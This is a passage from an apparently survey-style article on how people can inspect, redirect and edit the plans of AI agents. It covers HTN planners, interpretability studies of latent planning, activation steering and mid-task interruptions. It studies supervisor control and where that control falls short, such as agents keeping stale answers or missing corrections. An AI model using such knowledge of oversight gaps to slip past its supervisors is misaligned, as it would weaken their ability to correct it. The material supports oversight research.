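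Their results use three terms from complexity theory. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows an algorithm that quickly solves every case. A NEXPTIME-complete problem is harder, and no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a strictly semi-decidable problem, a program can eventually confirm every "yes", but no program can recognise every "no", so a planner may search forever for a plan that doesn't exist.

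| The supervisor's request | What else the planner may change | Difficulty for an HTN planner |
|---|---|---|
| Put step *a* before step *b* | Nothing | NP-complete |
| Put step *a* before step *b* | The order of the other steps | NP-complete |
| Add, remove or replace one action | Nothing | NP-complete |
| Stop relying on a particular effect of an action | Nothing | NP-complete |
| Put step *a* before step *b*, with at most *k* changes | Up to *k* steps or ordering constraints, added or removed | NEXPTIME-complete |
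| Find any plan with action *a* before action *b* | Everything | Strictly semi-decidable |
| Find any plan that includes certain tasks | Everything | Strictly semi-decidable, or NEXPTIME-complete if no task can recur inside itself |
| Find any plan that avoids certain actions | Everything | Strictly semi-decidable |

A classical planner can add, remove or replace one action in polynomial time, and can also impose an order in polynomial time if nothing else may change. Finding any plan with *a* before *b* is PSPACE-complete, so it can take very long, but a program can always get an answer.

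Adding, removing or replacing an action is harder because the planner must find a way to derive exactly the new plan's actions from the methods, which is the test the payment example failed. Behnke and colleagues had already shown that this test is NP-complete by itself. The first request in the table is hard because an HTN plan may leave the order of some steps open, and the definition they used requires only one of the possible orders to be executable. If every possible order had to work, that request would take only polynomial time.

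The first request is also of limited use, because the answer is no whenever the plan already puts *b* before *a*. A supervisor who wants to swap two steps in a fixed sequence needs the second version, in which the planner may rearrange the other steps.

No program can always tell whether an HTN problem has a plan, even when the user makes no request, so the requests aren't what makes the strictly semi-decidable problems undecidable. Avoiding an action is simple in itself, since the planner can delete the action from its model and start again. The undecidability comes from methods that can lead back to the same task. Banning these methods isn't a practical fix, because they are often the natural way to describe an activity. The air-travel method, for example, contains two smaller travel tasks.

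These are also worst-case results, and a planner may check a twelve-step delivery plan in an instant. The NEXPTIME-complete result depends on allowing an enormous number of changes. Behnke and colleagues suggest that a limit of about ten might be manageable, which would also keep the new plan recognisable to the person who asked for it. For the undecidable requests, they recommend switching to an easier problem after a certain time. "No plan found" then tells a supervisor only that none has been found yet, because a longer search might have succeeded.

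In 2016 Behnke and colleagues knew of no HTN system that could handle these requests to change a finished plan, though such systems existed for classical planning. Many of their proofs translate a request into a problem that ordinary HTN planners can already solve, which gives a practical way to build such a system.

Sometimes a planner rejects a supervisor's correct change because its methods are wrong. For example, the researcher may have paid for the taxi in advance, so the plan doesn't need a payment step. In *Change the World*, Lin and Bercher (2021) study the reverse problem, where a person supplies a plan and the computer looks for changes to the model that would make the plan legal. Those changes would apply to later trips too, so someone should check that the new method doesn't also allow plans that skip payment when the fare is still owed.

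### When the plan fails on the road

The agent may also have to change its plan because the planning model was wrong. Höller, Bercher and colleagues point out in *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation* that planning models leave out many details of the real system, so a plan can fail during execution. The agent can then modify the old plan or plan again from the new situation.

Replanning is awkward for an HTN planner. Suppose truck 4 has loaded the clinic's supplies and then reaches a closed bridge. If the planner starts afresh with the task of delivering supplies, its methods may produce a plan that sends the truck to the depot to load supplies it already has on board. A classical planner would need only the supplies' current location and their destination. An HTN planner has to treat the loading as the beginning of the new plan and find a way to continue that its methods allow.

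The hierarchy can make a repair smaller. If only the route to the clinic has failed, the planner may be able to replace that part and leave the other deliveries unchanged, so a supervisor who has already approved the plan has less to reread. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for teams of robots, in which each robot's local software manages its own part of a plan computed beforehand. When something fails, the software tries to repair that part locally, which reduces how much the robots need to communicate.

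### What the supervisor can see

The hierarchy also gives the supervisor names for groups of actions. In the eight-step plan, the last three actions make up one task, travel from the airport to the hotel. The supervisor can ask for another way to do that task while keeping the flight, without listing the actions to remove. The planner can then look for another method and check that the whole plan is still legal.

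A BDI agent on the same trip would give a supervisor less to review, because it might buy the plane ticket before choosing how to get from the airport to the hotel. The HTN planner plans that journey before anyone spends money, so a supervisor who objects to the second taxi can say so in time. A supervisor who wants to approve every purchase can also review them all at once instead of waiting for each request.

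The BDI agent has the advantage later on. If there are no taxis at the Philadelphia airport, it looks for whichever plan applies at that moment, while the HTN plan has failed and needs repair. An HTN planner also does not by itself pause an agent or clean up after an aborted task. Those abilities have to come from the program that executes the plan or from further planning.

SHOP2's basic procedure returns only a list of actions. To explain why the researcher is getting into a taxi (to catch a flight), or to find all the actions that belong to one task, the system also has to record how the planner broke each task down.

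### Who writes the methods?

All of this depends on someone having written the methods correctly. The developers of SHOP, SHOP2's predecessor, wrote its domain descriptions by hand for the 2000 planning competition. Their mistakes in two domains caused the planner to produce incorrect solutions, and the judges disqualified it from both. The proof that the planner works correctly didn't prevent this, because it holds only if the description is correct. Myers's advice also requires features and roles. She argues that errors in these are less serious because they don't affect which plans are legal, but a missing label can still make advice ineffective, as it can a permission rule in TRAC.

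An obvious response is to have an LLM write the methods, but an early attempt to generate complete models at once went badly. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,270 planning problems in ordinary English and asked it for complete formal models. The planner found a plan for 17.67% of the classical models but only 0.75% of the hierarchical ones. The descriptions contained no hierarchy, so the LLM had to invent one. Much stronger LLMs have appeared since, so these figures are probably a poor guide to what LLMs can do now. Even with a higher score, though, a model that yields a plan may describe a different problem from the one in the text, as the researchers point out.

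Another approach is to keep the planner in control and use the LLM only to supply what is missing. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) does this with GPT-4-turbo. In one example, the planner has no method for rescuing a survivor called Maria. The LLM proposes that a drone fly to her, pick her up, fly back and set her down in a safe place. The planner works through these actions and checks that Maria ends up there. It then works backwards from that outcome to find the conditions the actions need, replaces specific names with variables, and stores the result as a method. It can use this method for the next survivor without calling the LLM again.

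This worked poorly when the missing method was at the top of the hierarchy, because the LLM then had to solve the entire problem in one go. The system also couldn't learn methods that repeat, so after seeing a rescue of two survivors, it would learn a method for exactly two.

The same researchers, Xu and Muñoz-Avila, improved on this in October 2026 in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*. They start with no methods and let the LLM solve very small problems first. A program checks each solution, picks out the subtasks it accomplished, and turns them into lessons ordered from the simplest tasks to the most complex. The learned methods can now contain compound tasks.

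They tested the system on four domains: search and rescue, a factory, a transport problem, and the same transport problem disguised with random names. Without the lessons, the system failed on medium and large problems in the factory and disguised domains because it reached its limit of 30 requests to the LLM. With the lessons, it learned most of the methods it needed from the tiny problems and reused those methods on the larger ones. The researchers claim that the lessons substantially reduce the amount of text the LLM has to process, but in the two simpler domains the lessons increased it. When a human expert chose the lessons, the planner needed no help from the LLM during the tests in any domain.

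The reply has some merit, because a person no longer has to write every method. But in these experiments people still wrote the operators and stated what each task should achieve, and the system could check a new method only against those statements. If the stated effect of travel is only that the researcher is at the hotel, a method that leaves out paying the driver would pass the check. The planner would then add that method to its library and accept the change it would once have rejected.

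## Does an LLM agent plan inside the network, and can that plan be changed?

An HTN planner stores its methods and its finished plan in memory, so a supervisor who finds a mistake knows where to correct it. An LLM agent may have no such record. Any plan it hasn't written down must be in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Researchers have found such planning in language models, mostly a few words ahead, and have sometimes changed it. They have not yet turned this into a practical way to direct a working agent.

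### One turn of the loop

Many LLM agents follow a pattern called ReAct, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). At step *t*, the agent's context is everything it has observed (*o*) and done (*a*) so far:

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

The model supplies a policy, π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), which gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. ReAct's new idea was to let the model write thoughts as well as actions. A thought only adds to the context that the model reads before choosing what to do next. It doesn't affect the environment or return an observation.

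Suppose an agent of this kind is directing truck 4. One turn goes as follows:

1. The scaffold assembles the context, which includes the supervisor's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the agent's earlier thoughts, actions and results.
2. The model processes this text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new activations from those of this token and the tokens before it.
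3. From the activations at the last token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model has written a thought ("The bridge is closed, so I'll try the coast road") and an action (a call to the route-finding tool).
4. The scaffold carries out the action and receives the result.
5. It adds the thought, the action and the result to the context and returns to step 1.

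The software only has to keep the text from one turn to the next, and can discard all the activations after step 3. Many systems cache some activations to save time, but the model could recompute them from the same text. If the model formed an unwritten plan while reading the supervisor's order, it may well form the same plan on the next turn, because the order is still in the context. But nothing in the loop stores that plan or marks it as adopted.

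A BDI agent would keep its intention to deliver the clinic's supplies even if somebody deleted the log of how it adopted that intention. If somebody deletes every message about the clinic from an LLM agent's context, the agent has no other record of the delivery. Training leaves models with habits, such as a usual order of work when fixing code, but not with a commitment to this particular delivery.

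Scaffolds delete messages because long tasks can outgrow the context. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested the effect of this on Llama-3.1-70B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating something and putting it away. With its full history, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs. When the scaffold kept only the system prompt and the four latest messages, the rate fell to 22.0%. It was no better, at 20.7%, when the scaffold also kept the agent's written plan. One likely reason is that a plan doesn't show which steps the agent has already carried out. A BDI interpreter has that information in its stack of intentions, but this agent had lost most of the record of its actions.

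Mehta and Datta also tried to measure how long a written plan affects the model's activations. They asked the agent for a plan before its second action, then replayed the same actions and observations with the request and the plan left out. Just before each action, they compared the activations with the plan (*h*A) and without it (*h*B):

difference = 1 − cos(*h*A, *h*B)

This difference is 0 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Averaged over 15 layers, it was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. This drop doesn't establish that the model forgets its plan after one step, because the replayed history still contained the agent's later thoughts, which may repeat parts of the plan. If they do, both histories contained parts of the plan by the second action, which could explain the smaller difference.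 In a small exploratory test of Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it acts, the difference grew over time.

### A plan to say "accountant"

An agent could still plan within a single turn. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that

1. causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning), and
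2. causes the model to produce words in between that prepare for it (backward planning).

The second condition rules out many cases in which a model merely represents the answer early. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing this representation may stop it from naming Austin later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation didn't shape the words leading up to "Austin".

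Their main example does meet both conditions. The model has to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", and it can reliably choose between "a" and "an" only if it has already selected the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). All of them usually chose "a" when it was right. The two smallest never chose "an", the middle two sometimes did, and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

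To find out why, they broke the activations down into features, components that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". On examples that a model had got wrong, multiplying the features by five greatly improved its choices, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because "a" is so common that the models choose it by default.

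This result might have a simpler explanation than planning. The "accountant" features might raise the probability of "an" directly, through a learned association. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing the model's other features while they changed the planning features. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate features, including some that promote the choice of "a" or "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that is a less plausible explanation for another task, in which the largest model could continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is", in preparation for the number 1. Some smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

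### Most models look back for the rhyme

Choosing an article takes only one word of foresight, but writing a rhyming couplet can take more, because a writer who thinks of the rhyme first can build the whole second line around it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to follow a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the experimenters suppressed features for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The suppression changed both the rhyme and the words before it, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

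Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fairly good rate given that it rhymed only about 60% of the time without interference. The second line also changed, but the change didn't prepare for the new rhyme. With its last word removed, the new line was no more likely than the original to lead the model to that rhyme. Most of the time, the model seemed to begin the second line with little planning, then retrieve the rhyme from the first line as it neared the end. The models showed a few signs of planning over short phrases such as "in the night", but even the largest rarely planned several tokens ahead.

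Maar and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that even models with a billion parameters plan implicitly. They changed the activations at a single token in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. This could alter both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

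The two studies disagree partly because of where they change the activations. Maar and colleagues used whichever position worked best, which could be the last word of the first line. A change there might just give the model a different word to rhyme with when it later attends to that position, rather than alter a plan.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested this directly by comparing the last word of the first line with the line break that follows it. The researchers first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. In ordinary text, a probe predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, a probe at the line break did far better at predicting the final rhyme, also about eight tokens away. In all three model families, the signal at the line break was strongest in the largest model. On this evidence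 alone, the larger models would all seem to plan.

Ma and Rui then ran a model on a first line ending in "fright", but replaced the activations at one position with those from a line ending in "fear". When they did this at the last word, one model went on to write "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". This worked well in most models. At the line break, it worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where it redirected up to 63% of the rhymes. A probe could read the rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing the activations there had almost no effect on what they wrote.

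Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, which copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break about halfway through the network's layers. Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. The 63% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs of lines, but the contrast with the other models is clear, and a second method gave the same pattern. Size can't fully explain the contrast, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

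A supervisor who wants to change an agent's plan should therefore be wary of methods that only read the plan from the activations, because even when the reading is accurate, the network may act on a different copy of the information.

One result from Maar and colleagues is hard to explain by looking back. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. In every model, the missing word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. The second line must therefore have contained some preparation for the rhyme, but that preparation may have begun only a few words before the missing one, as with "in the night".

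### From words to moves

Reasoning in words doesn't seem to require much foresight inside the network. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict what a model would write next in its reasoning. For the next two tokens, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time, but usually not for tokens beyond that. Predictions further ahead worked only on tasks with a repetitive structure, and there was no sign of a precise overall plan early in the reasoning.

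*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines something closer to an agent's plan. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through small mazes one move at a time, and trained a probe on its activations to predict its next ten moves all at once. The probe got the first move right 66% of the time using activations from after the model had finished reasoning, but only 41.5% of the time using those from before it began. The earlier activations were better for predicting the first five moves together, but even then the probe got all five right only 7.3% of the time.

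Random guessing would get five moves right about once in a thousand tries, so the activations contain some information about the route. But random guessing is easy to beat, since a route through a maze often continues in the same direction for several squares. The probe may also have missed part of the plan. Even so, a supervisor couldn't approve a route based on predictions that are wrong more than nine times in ten.

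Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's attention from the wider environment to the next move. After reasoning, a probe was also worse at reconstructing the maze from the activations. They then tried to change the agent's behaviour by inserting activations from a maze with the agent or goal in a different place. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, at either the tokens describing the maze or the token just before the action, which is close to giving the model a different maze.

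### A plan that researchers could edit

The clearest example of an editable plan inside a network comes from a much smaller system that doesn't use language. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, without being given a planner or a model of how the game works. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck for good, so planning ahead helps. The researchers cite earlier evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, but they went further by changing the plan and observing what the agent did.

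The researchers guessed that the network might plan one square at a time, so they looked inside it for two facts about each square of the 8 × 8 board: from which direction the agent would next step onto the square, if ever, and in which direction it would next push a box off it, if ever. Simple probes could read both facts from the part of the network that corresponded to each square. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board.

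The routes also changed in ways that looked like planning. The network extended them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, its routes became more accurate while it waited.

To edit the plan, they used the probe itself. For each possible answer *k*, the probe has a vector *w*ₖ, a list of numbers that it compares with the activations. Adding this vector to the activations *g* for the square at (*x*, *y*) pushes the network towards that answer:

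*g′*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) + *w*ₖ

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long one. With this change in the network's final layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time. In a second set of levels, they got it to push a box the long way round 80.6% of the time. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. In the examples they show, the rest of the decoded route also changed to fit.

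This is very close to telling a truck to avoid the bridge and take the coast road. Bush and colleagues didn't have to specify every move, because the network worked out the rest of the route. But they had to add the "never" vectors at every step, so the edit was more like holding a plan in place than changing a stored plan once. They wrote the test levels by hand, 25 of each type, and rotated or reflected them to make 200.

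### How far is this from a working agent's plan?

The plan was unusually easy to find in Sokoban because each square has its own place in the network, the agent can move in only four directions, and the researchers could guess in advance what a plan would consist of. A coding agent's plan might include "change the database, then run the tests, but ask before deleting the old table". Nobody has shown where a language model would represent the order of those steps, or the condition on the last one, if it represents them at all.

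The planning distances also differ greatly. Writing "an accountant" requires looking one word ahead, and writing a couplet requires looking about eight tokens ahead. The readable part of a maze route covers a handful of moves. The coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed typically had dozens of actions, and many such actions depend on results the agent hasn't seen yet, such as an error message from a test. A latent plan for the whole session would have to cover these possibilities, and the model would have to reconstruct it from the text on every turn.

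An agent may not need a long plan inside the network. It could plan a step or two ahead there and rely on its written plan and the history for everything else. That would fit the maze results, in which reasoning made the next move easier to read from the network and the longer route harder to read.

Larger models may well plan further, since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size. None of these studies examined the internals of the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that the way models learn could matter. In early training, a model predicts each word of an existing text and always receives the correct previous words, so it never has to continue from its own bad choice of "a". Reinforcement learning on a model's own output, in which earlier mistakes affect the final reward, might encourage more planning. The Sokoban network, which did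 learn to plan, learned from the consequences of its own moves.

### Steering without finding the plan

A supervisor might not need to find a plan in order to influence what an agent does. Activation steering pushes a model towards a general kind of behaviour. In its simplest form, a researcher collects *N* pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without, and averages the difference between their activations at a chosen layer:

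*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻)

While the model is running, the software then adds this vector to its activations, with a number α that sets the strength:

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

For example, each pair might consist of a question followed by "Answer in lowercase" and the same question alone. Adding the resulting vector should make the model answer a new question in lowercase without that instruction. Other versions take the vector from a probe, or change only selected attention heads.

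Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, compared several such methods with the obvious alternative of writing the instruction in the prompt. They covered five domains:

- **Following instructions:** obey a rule about format, such as using no commas.
- **Using tools:** call a tool, ask for missing information, or decline if no tool is suitable.
- **Reasoning:** solve mathematics problems.
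- **Shortening reasoning:** reach the answer in fewer words without losing accuracy.
- **Recognising danger:** judge whether an agent's next command is safe, given what has happened so far.

The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order. The last column uses whichever steering method did best for each model and measure.

| Measure | No steering | Instruction in the prompt | Best steering method |
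|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a rule about format | 3.2 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 95.6 / 90.9 / 89.9 | 39.3 / 28.0 / 34.0 |
| Makes the right decision about a tool | 32.0 / 25.7 / 38.7 | 40.5 / 41.0 / 65.7 | 42.0 / 29.2 / 46.3 |
| Makes the right decision, then the right call once it becomes possible | 13.0 / 2.0 / 20.5 | 24.5 / 20.8 / 45.3 | 18.3 / 4.0 / 26.5 |
| Completes a tool task over several turns | 8.3 / 3.0 / 0.5 | 9.5 / 4.7 / 1.0 | 10.5 / 7.0 / 1.2 |
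| Solves problems from the MATH500 test | 81.4 / 48.6 / 50.4 | 79.3 / 52.1 / 47.9 | 84.3 / 51.8 / 51.1 |
| Judges a command correctly as safe or unsafe | 37.2 / 34.7 / 33.8 | 46.9 / 51.1 / 48.9 | 48.3 / 46.1 / 51.1 |

Prompting easily beats steering on rules about format, even though Cai and colleagues gave steering an advantage by choosing each method's strength and layer by its score on the same 200 questions they used for the final result. No steering method got a model to end its answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!". Once again, the researchers could detect information inside the model but couldn't use it to control the model. In Qwen3-8B, 650 of the 1,152 attention heads perfectly distinguished prompts with that instruction from prompts without it, yet changing the heads selected by this test never produced the sentence.

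Steering did slightly better than prompting on tool tasks that lasted several turns, which most resemble an agent's work. But the margins were small. Out of 600 conversations, steering's lead was six with Qwen and one with Gemma. All three models are also weak by late 2026 standards, and they failed most of the tasks whatever method was used.

The strongest steering method for shortening Llama's reasoning cut its length by 22.8%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt asking for shorter reasoning cut the length by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%. Improvements on one set of mathematics problems also didn't reliably carry over to others. A supervisor who steers an agent towards shorter reasoning could therefore make it worse at its task without noticing.

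Mehta and Datta tried something closer to steering a plan. They took the direction in which a written plan had shifted Llama-3.1-70B's activations and added it while the agent worked on household tasks. At the lowest strength, the success rate rose from 54.7% to 56.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At higher strengths, it fell by 3.3 percentage points. The agent may still have followed its plan more closely, since the test measured only success. But the results give a supervisor no reason to prefer this method to a written reminder.

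Steering is also hard to use during a task. It requires access to the model's activations, which companies that offer their models only as an online service generally don't provide. Somebody has to prepare the examples and test the vector beforehand. The vector also affects behavior too broadly. A researcher could probably make truck 4's agent ask for permission more often, but the supervisor wanted it to ask before giving up on a high-priority survey, not before every turn. The supervisor can state that condition in one sentence of the prompt.

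## What can ordinary instructions steer, and what is lost without a plan to inspect?

A supervisor can send an LLM agent a new instruction mid-task, and the model will normally read it before choosing a later action. By then the agent may have filled in forms, sent messages and drawn conclusions based on the old instructions, and the new one doesn't undo any of that. Experiments from 2026 show that agents often adapt to a changed request anyway, but they didn't test whether agents keep following an order that has to hold for the rest of the task.

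### Changing a request halfway

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a test called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. An LLM rewrote each task as an opening request and a later message that together meant the same as the original, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They did this in three ways:

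- **Addition:** the message supplies a missing detail.
- **Revision:** the message corrects a mistake, such as the wrong date.
- **Retraction:** the message drops a condition that the user no longer wants.

To decide when to interrupt, they ran the agent on the opening request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed that run, inserted the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue. They judged the outcome by the corrected request and plotted how quickly the agent succeeded:

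SR(*k*) = (tasks completed within *k* actions of the message) / (all tasks)

As a baseline, they also judged the uninterrupted runs by the corrected request, which the agent had never seen. The table gives final success rates in percent, first with the message and then without it.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 / 13 | 54 / 2 | 52 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 / 13 | 41 / 4 | 39 / 26 |
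| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 / 8 | 37 / 5 | 38 / 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 / 12 | 26 / 2 | 30 / 16 |
| Qwen3 | 27 / 8 | 26 / 1 | 28 / 20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 / 8 | 18 / 2 | 19 / 13 |

The revisions give the clearest evidence that the message worked. Opus completed 89 of the 165 tasks with the correction and 4 without it, and its success rate passed 50% within about 15 actions. Success rates generally rose steeply for about ten actions and then levelled off, so agents that adapted usually did so soon.

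Retractions are more puzzling. Opus completed 30% of those tasks although nobody told it to drop the extra condition, even though every message was supposed to be necessary. Either Opus overlooked the condition in some tasks, or the condition made no difference to the answer.

The failures don't all come from the change of mind either. The study has no runs in which the agent received the corrected request at the start, and Opus might have failed many of the other 76 revision tasks even then. Much stronger models have also appeared since, so the gap between the two numbers in each cell is more informative than the first number alone.

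An agent can read a user's message and still fail to act on it correctly. In one example, the user had asked whether it was quicker to walk or drive to Carnegie Mellon University, and the agent had entered a starting point on the map site. The user then asked it to start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent never properly replaced the old starting point in the form, so it compared routes from the wrong place. In the successful run, it changed the form, recalculated both routes and answered.

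Opus did somewhat worse when the message came only a fifth of the way through (47%) than when it came later (55% to 57%). Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models instead do worse when the message comes late. But in their results, three of Haiku's four rows for interrupted runs are identical to DeepSeek's, including the score on every website. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison needs checking.

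### Answering the old question

An agent can also look up the right information and then answer the wrong question. *STEERSEARCH* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls this answer-target anchoring. In its example, an agent has found that Louis Dunbar played for the Harlem Globetrotters, and the user interrupts to ask how many countries that team has played in. The agent searches for the number but still gives the team's name as its final answer.

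They measured how well small search agents coped with such interruptions by splitting complex questions into chains of simpler ones. Each new question arrived while the agent was working on the one before, and only the last answer counted. When trained only on uninterrupted searches, an agent based on Qwen2.5-3B got 11.1% right and one based on Qwen3-4B got 36.6%. Adding interruptions to the training raised these scores to 31.3% and 44.6%, without making the agents worse at ordinary questions.

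But much of the difficulty seems to come from working out which of several questions to answer, and the interruptions probably weren't the main problem. When the agents without interruption training received the whole chain of questions at once, they scored 16.5% and 34.3%, so the newer model did slightly better when the questions interrupted it. Both agents did better on the original complex questions.

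In the study, leaving an old, finished answer in the context did more harm than leaving unfinished reasoning there. It may therefore help for a supervisor to interrupt an agent before it gives a final answer, or to tell it explicitly that the earlier answer no longer matters.

### A second model as supervisor

The message could also come from another model. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B monitor a search agent based on the weaker Qwen2.5-7B. The supervising model read the goal and the history so far, estimated whether a message would change the outcome, and wrote one if the estimate was high enough. The messages were meant to correct goal drift, in which an agent keeps working on a smaller task, such as searching again for a fact it has already found.

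Without special training, the supervisor raised the agent's average score from 42.7 to 44.5 out of 100. The researchers then trained it by returning to points in earlier runs, trying several messages at each, and rewarding those that led to better answers. The trained supervisor raised the score to 49.4 with fewer than one message per task. The same model improved the score less when it planned the task beforehand or checked the answer afterwards, even after training for those jobs.

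When the supervisor intervened as often as possible, the gain rose to 17.1 points, though some of that may reflect a stronger model doing more of the work. But in a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened every time one agent handed work to another lowered the score by 7.1 points and increased the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, looked more closely at when to intervene. They took 1,864 runs by agents based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B and tried four kinds of message after every step except the last. These included instructions to reflect on the goal and next actions chosen by a stronger model. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. The best step for intervening depended heavily on the kind of message, and measures of the agent's uncertainty were much better at identifying failing runs than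 at finding the step where a message would help.

On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, every kind of message lowered the average score of runs that had been succeeding. The largest average drop was 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale where 1 is success. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers compared new endings with runs that had already succeeded, and an agent might sometimes fail on a second attempt even without a message. Still, interrupting a working agent to help it risks making it fail, though a supervisor who has changed their mind has less choice, because the agent can't succeed at the new request without hearing about it.

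### Requests that nobody foresaw

A plan library allows only the changes its programmers prepared for, so TRAC's truck couldn't skip the school and the HTN travel planner couldn't use a train. An LLM agent can accept both requests as ordinary sentences, without anyone having to write a new plan, label it with features or learn an interpreter's vocabulary.

The supervisor can also give a reason. If told "Skip the school, because everyone there has already left", a capable agent can infer that it should also skip the church next door if that turns out to be empty. A TRAC rule that removed the school from a list would give the agent no reason to skip the church. An instruction such as "ask me before doing anything that would be hard to undo" can also cover a command that no programmer thought to list.

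This is a strong reason to redirect agents in ordinary language, especially in work such as coding, where each step depends on the result of the last. A system that accepted only changes prepared in advance would have rejected the request to start from Randyland unless someone had made the starting point adjustable. Replacing all ordinary-language instructions with formal rules would make LLM agents much less useful.

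### The seven operations without a plan

If an LLM agent hasn't written down a plan and no outside software enforces one, an instruction may fail because the supervisor has no part of a plan to refer to. For example, they can't remove the fourth step if the steps aren't listed anywhere a person can read. Even if the supervisor can say exactly what they want, they may have no assurance that the agent will still follow the instruction forty actions later.

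The table applies this distinction to the seven operations. Several of them have parts with different answers.

| What the supervisor wants | Without a written or enforced plan | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Require permission for a class of actions | Possible without a guarantee | A check between the choice and the action |
| Choose between methods | Possible without a guarantee | A list of the alternatives, and assurance about later choices |
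| Fix a parameter | Possible without a guarantee | One stored value that every later step reads |
| Add a step | Possible without a guarantee | Assurance that the agent will reach it |
| Remove or reorder steps the agent already intends | Impossible as an edit | The steps themselves |
| Pause and resume the whole agent | Unaffected | Nothing, if the scaffold can pause the loop |
| Set one task aside and return to it | Possible without a guarantee | A record that the task is waiting |
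| Stop the agent | Unaffected | Nothing, if the scaffold can end the run |
| Clean up after an abort | Possible without a guarantee | A list of what needs cleaning up, and how |
| Look up the next step and its purpose | Impossible | The record to look in |
| Ask the agent about them | Possible without a guarantee | Assurance that the answer is accurate |

### Permission, and an inbox that lost its rule

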